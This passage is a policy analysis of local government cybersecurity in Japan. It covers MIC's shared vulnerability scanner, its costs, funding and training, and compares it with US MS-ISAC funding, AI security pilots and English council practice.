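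Use of the scanner is voluntary. The ordinance requires authorities to gather information about security, and MIC recommends the scanner as one way to do it, as did the minister in his August letter. A participant in the hearing asked whether MIC might later press all authorities to join, and officials replied that each one decides for itself. This respects self-government, but the authorities that would gain most may not apply. The first difficulty MIC lists is that many authorities do not yet understand what the system is for.

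### What the scanner saves

The national government is paying the whole cost of building the system, ¥450 million ($2.8 million). MIC officials had heard of cases in which an authority acting alone would pay about ¥10 million ($63,000). Multiplied by the number of authorities, this gives:

1,788 × ¥10 million = ¥17.88 billion ($113 million)

On these figures, building one shared system would cost about ¥252,000 ($1,600) per authority, while buying separately would cost about 40 times as much.

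The comparison overstates the savings from the shared system. The ¥450 million excludes running costs, which participating authorities will pay through fees. The ¥10 million comes from some expensive cases and is not an average, and MIC did not make clear whether it covers one year or several. Only a fifth of authorities had tested for vulnerabilities in three years, so most would never have bought a scanner, and for them the shared system adds expense as well as security.

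A more cautious way to judge the investment is by how many separate purchases the system must replace to recover its building cost. If each purchase costs ¥10 million, it must replace purchases by 45 authorities, or 2.5% of the total. If the typical price is only ¥1 million, it must replace 450, or about a quarter. The system could plausibly reach either number, though the fees would raise both.

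Neither calculation includes the cost of repairs. One participant in the hearing said that every flaw the scanner finds means more work for the town and its contractor, and that the state should help pay for that work as well as the fees. MIC officials answered that authorities don't have to fix everything and should start with the most dangerous flaws. They promised to discuss repair costs with the ministry's finance bureau. Ranking the flaws takes skill, and another participant doubted that towns could do it without help from MIC and the NCO.

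MIC hoped to set the fee by about September, in time for the authorities' next budgets. It does not appear to have announced the amount.

### Money for local authorities

For fiscal 2026, MIC provided for about ¥100 billion ($630 million) of local security spending through the local allocation tax. Under this system, the national government estimates what each authority needs to spend and what it can raise itself, and pays the difference. The estimate of spending needs now includes authorised break-in tests, risk assessments and better protection for staff computers.

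¥100 billion spread evenly would be about ¥56 million per authority. The actual amounts vary greatly, and an authority rich enough to cover its own estimated needs gets nothing. Authorities can also lawfully spend the money as they like, despite the minister's August letter, so money calculated from estimated security costs can go to repairing a bridge.

Since April 2026, authorities have also been able to use a special type of bond to pay for systems that continuously monitor for unauthorised access. Suppose a town buys such a system for ¥10 million. It can borrow 90%, or ¥9 million, and the national government covers half of the repayments through the allocation tax. Leaving interest aside, the town pays ¥5.5 million. It still needs staff or a contractor to respond to the alarms every year.

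MIC has asked for ¥5.54 billion ($35 million) for local government cybersecurity in fiscal 2027. The request covers an advice desk, expert response teams, training, a trial in which several authorities share a zero-trust system, and the renewal of the security clouds that filter municipal internet traffic. It is about a third more than the ¥81 million in the regular budget for fiscal 2026 and the ¥4.03 billion in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025 combined.

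In a 2026 public review of the security cloud subsidy, outside experts wanted better evidence that such spending works. They accepted the number of serious incidents as an important measure but suggested adding others, such as how much each prefecture's security had improved. Serious incidents are rare, so a prefecture could go years without one by luck.

### Experts, training and shared staff

MIC wants to send teams of experts to towns that can't handle a cyberattack on their own. Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Expert Teams for Cyberattack-Hit Local Governments* (2026) reports that the ministry plans to hire outside IT professionals, including systems engineers, to limit the damage, restore systems and modify them after the emergency. The towns would keep primary responsibility, and MIC would use what the teams learned to warn other authorities.

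Such teams can help a great deal when attacks come one at a time. Suppose MIC had five teams and each incident occupied one team for two weeks (invented figures). The teams could handle 130 incidents a year if the attacks were evenly spaced, but only five at once. If an automated tool found and attacked the same weak device in 40 towns at once, 35 would have to wait for help. Outsiders also need time to learn an unfamiliar network. The working group warned that sending in experts who don't know the local systems often fails to give a town what it needs, and it preferred advisers who work with the same authority over a longer period.

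MIC has also created a two-week course at the Local Autonomy College, its training school for local officials. It scheduled the course for October and December 2026, with about 50 places each time. At this rate, it would take about 18 years to train one person from each authority. The course is mainly for prefectures and large cities, and MIC is considering easier courses, starting in fiscal 2027, for other municipalities at two other training institutes.

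NICT's CYDER exercise is much larger, with 3,989 people trained at 106 sessions in fiscal 2025, though some of them worked for companies or the national government. NICT plans to start testing exercises with a simulated AI attacker in fiscal 2027, if it gets the budget.

Much of this training is lost if the official who received it moves to the welfare department two years later. Japanese authorities rotate their staff regularly, which gives officials broad experience but explains why so many complained about handovers. The working group suggested keeping security specialists in their jobs for longer and showing them a route to promotion. Small towns have few senior IT posts, so the group also proposed staff exchanges with neighbouring authorities.

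Sharing staff may be the most practical answer for such towns. Hiroshima Prefecture and its municipalities recruit digital specialists together, and the prefecture lends them to municipalities that ask. Oita Prefecture selects companies that send specialists to municipalities and pays part of the cost. Five towns that each need a security expert one day a week can share a full-time one, although this works less well when all five need the expert on the same day. The shared expert would also notice when the same problem appeared in several towns.

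### American cities and the price of membership

In the United States, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which belongs to the non-profit Center for Internet Security, helps state and local governments prevent and respond to cyberattacks. Federal money kept basic membership free for more than 20 years. The federal cyber agency, CISA, announced a $10 million cut in March 2025 and ended its support that September, according to Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025).

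MS-ISAC then began charging its members and lost more than half of them. Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* explains that some cities and counties could not afford the fees, and some states had already passed their budgets for the year. By February 2026, eleven other states had bought membership for their whole territory, according to StateTech's *States Step Up as MS-ISAC Moves to Paid Model* (2026).

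Even a modest fee could likewise drive small towns away from Japan's shared scanner, especially if they learn the amount after their budgets are fixed. MIC's plan to announce the fee early and cover it through the allocation tax should reduce this risk. A prefecture could reduce it further by paying for all its municipalities, as the eleven states did.

CISA promised to fill the gap itself with grants, tools and expertise, according to Help Net Security's *CISA says it will fill the gap*. The grants come mainly from the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, which dates from 2021. Local governments can spend this money on MS-ISAC, as the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* confirms. Federal funds can therefore still reach the centre, but only if a local government gets a grant and chooses to spend it there.

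The grants are uncertain. SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026) reports that associations of state and local governments asked the Senate in June for $300 million a year, and that members of both houses had introduced bills to continue the programme until 2033. States must devote at least 80% of the money to local services, which would be $240 million of the amount requested. If they divided that equally among the country's roughly 39,000 counties, cities, towns and townships, each would get about $6,200, which in most places would not pay for a month of a security specialist's time. States can do more with the money by buying services for many local governments at once.

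Senator Mark Warner proposed a more direct solution in June, a bill to restore federal funding for MS-ISAC, according to GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026). Neither effort appears to have succeeded yet. StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026) reports that technology leaders from Florida, New York and Tennessee were still urging Congress to renew the grants in November, citing faster, AI-powered attacks.

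An attack on even one local institution can disrupt many lives. Heaton (2026), in *AI in Local Government*, describes how a ransomware group hit Cleveland Municipal Court in early 2025. The court closed for a week and took more than three weeks to return to normal. Staff worked without the internet, background checks stopped, and the court had to reschedule dozens of trials. Heaton does not attribute this attack to AI, but expects AI to make such attacks on cities more common.

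### AI help for small teams

Two American projects use AI to make up for missing staff. One is a programme that the National League of Cities (2026), which represents municipalities, began in August 2026 with the security company CyberAlliance. Cities can attend workshops, compare their security with that of similar places and use Sally AI, a tool that turns technical findings into plain advice about what to fix first. CyberAlliance says this should help cities whether they have two IT employees or 200.

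Participants in the Japanese hearing worried that a town with a long list of flaws may not know where to start, and the tool addresses this problem. However, a city with two IT employees still has only those two to do the repairs. The tool could also do harm if it ranks a dangerous flaw too low, because a small city has nobody to notice the mistake.

In September the Center for Internet Security (2026) and OpenAI announced a pilot in which state and local governments of different sizes will use OpenAI's technology to find security flaws, check that they are real, rank them and help repair them. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, described a "defender's window", a limited time in which defenders can use frontier AI to close gaps before attackers find them. The partners plan to publish guidance and lessons from the pilot. They have not promised to report how many flaws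 participants fix or how much staff time they save, which a town would need to know before paying for such a tool.

### English councils

England relies more on guidance and self-assessment. In October 2024 the government launched a version of the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework for councils. Councils assess themselves against it and can have outsiders check the result. Taking part is voluntary, so the system resembles Japan's before the 2024 amendment. However, English councils also have legal duties to protect personal data.

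The 2020 attack on the London borough of Hackney shows the harm that can follow when a council neglects basic security measures. That October, attackers encrypted about 440,000 of the council's files. The incident affected at least 280,000 residents, and some services did not return to normal until 2022. The data protection regulator found that the council had not made sure all its devices were patched and had left an insecure password on an unused account. It reprimanded the council instead of fining it. Regular external scans might have found the missing patches, at least on machines that faced the internet, but probably not the unused account.

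Britain also has some early evidence that central scanning leads to faster repairs. The government reported in February 2026 that a monitoring service covering about 6,000 public bodies had cut the time those bodies took to fix serious flaws in their domain-name systems from nearly two months to just over a week. These are the government's own figures, and domain-name settings are often easier to correct than an old tax system. MIC could collect similar evidence in its trial by recording the number of days between each alert and its repair, and comparing towns that get help from their prefecture with towns that don't.
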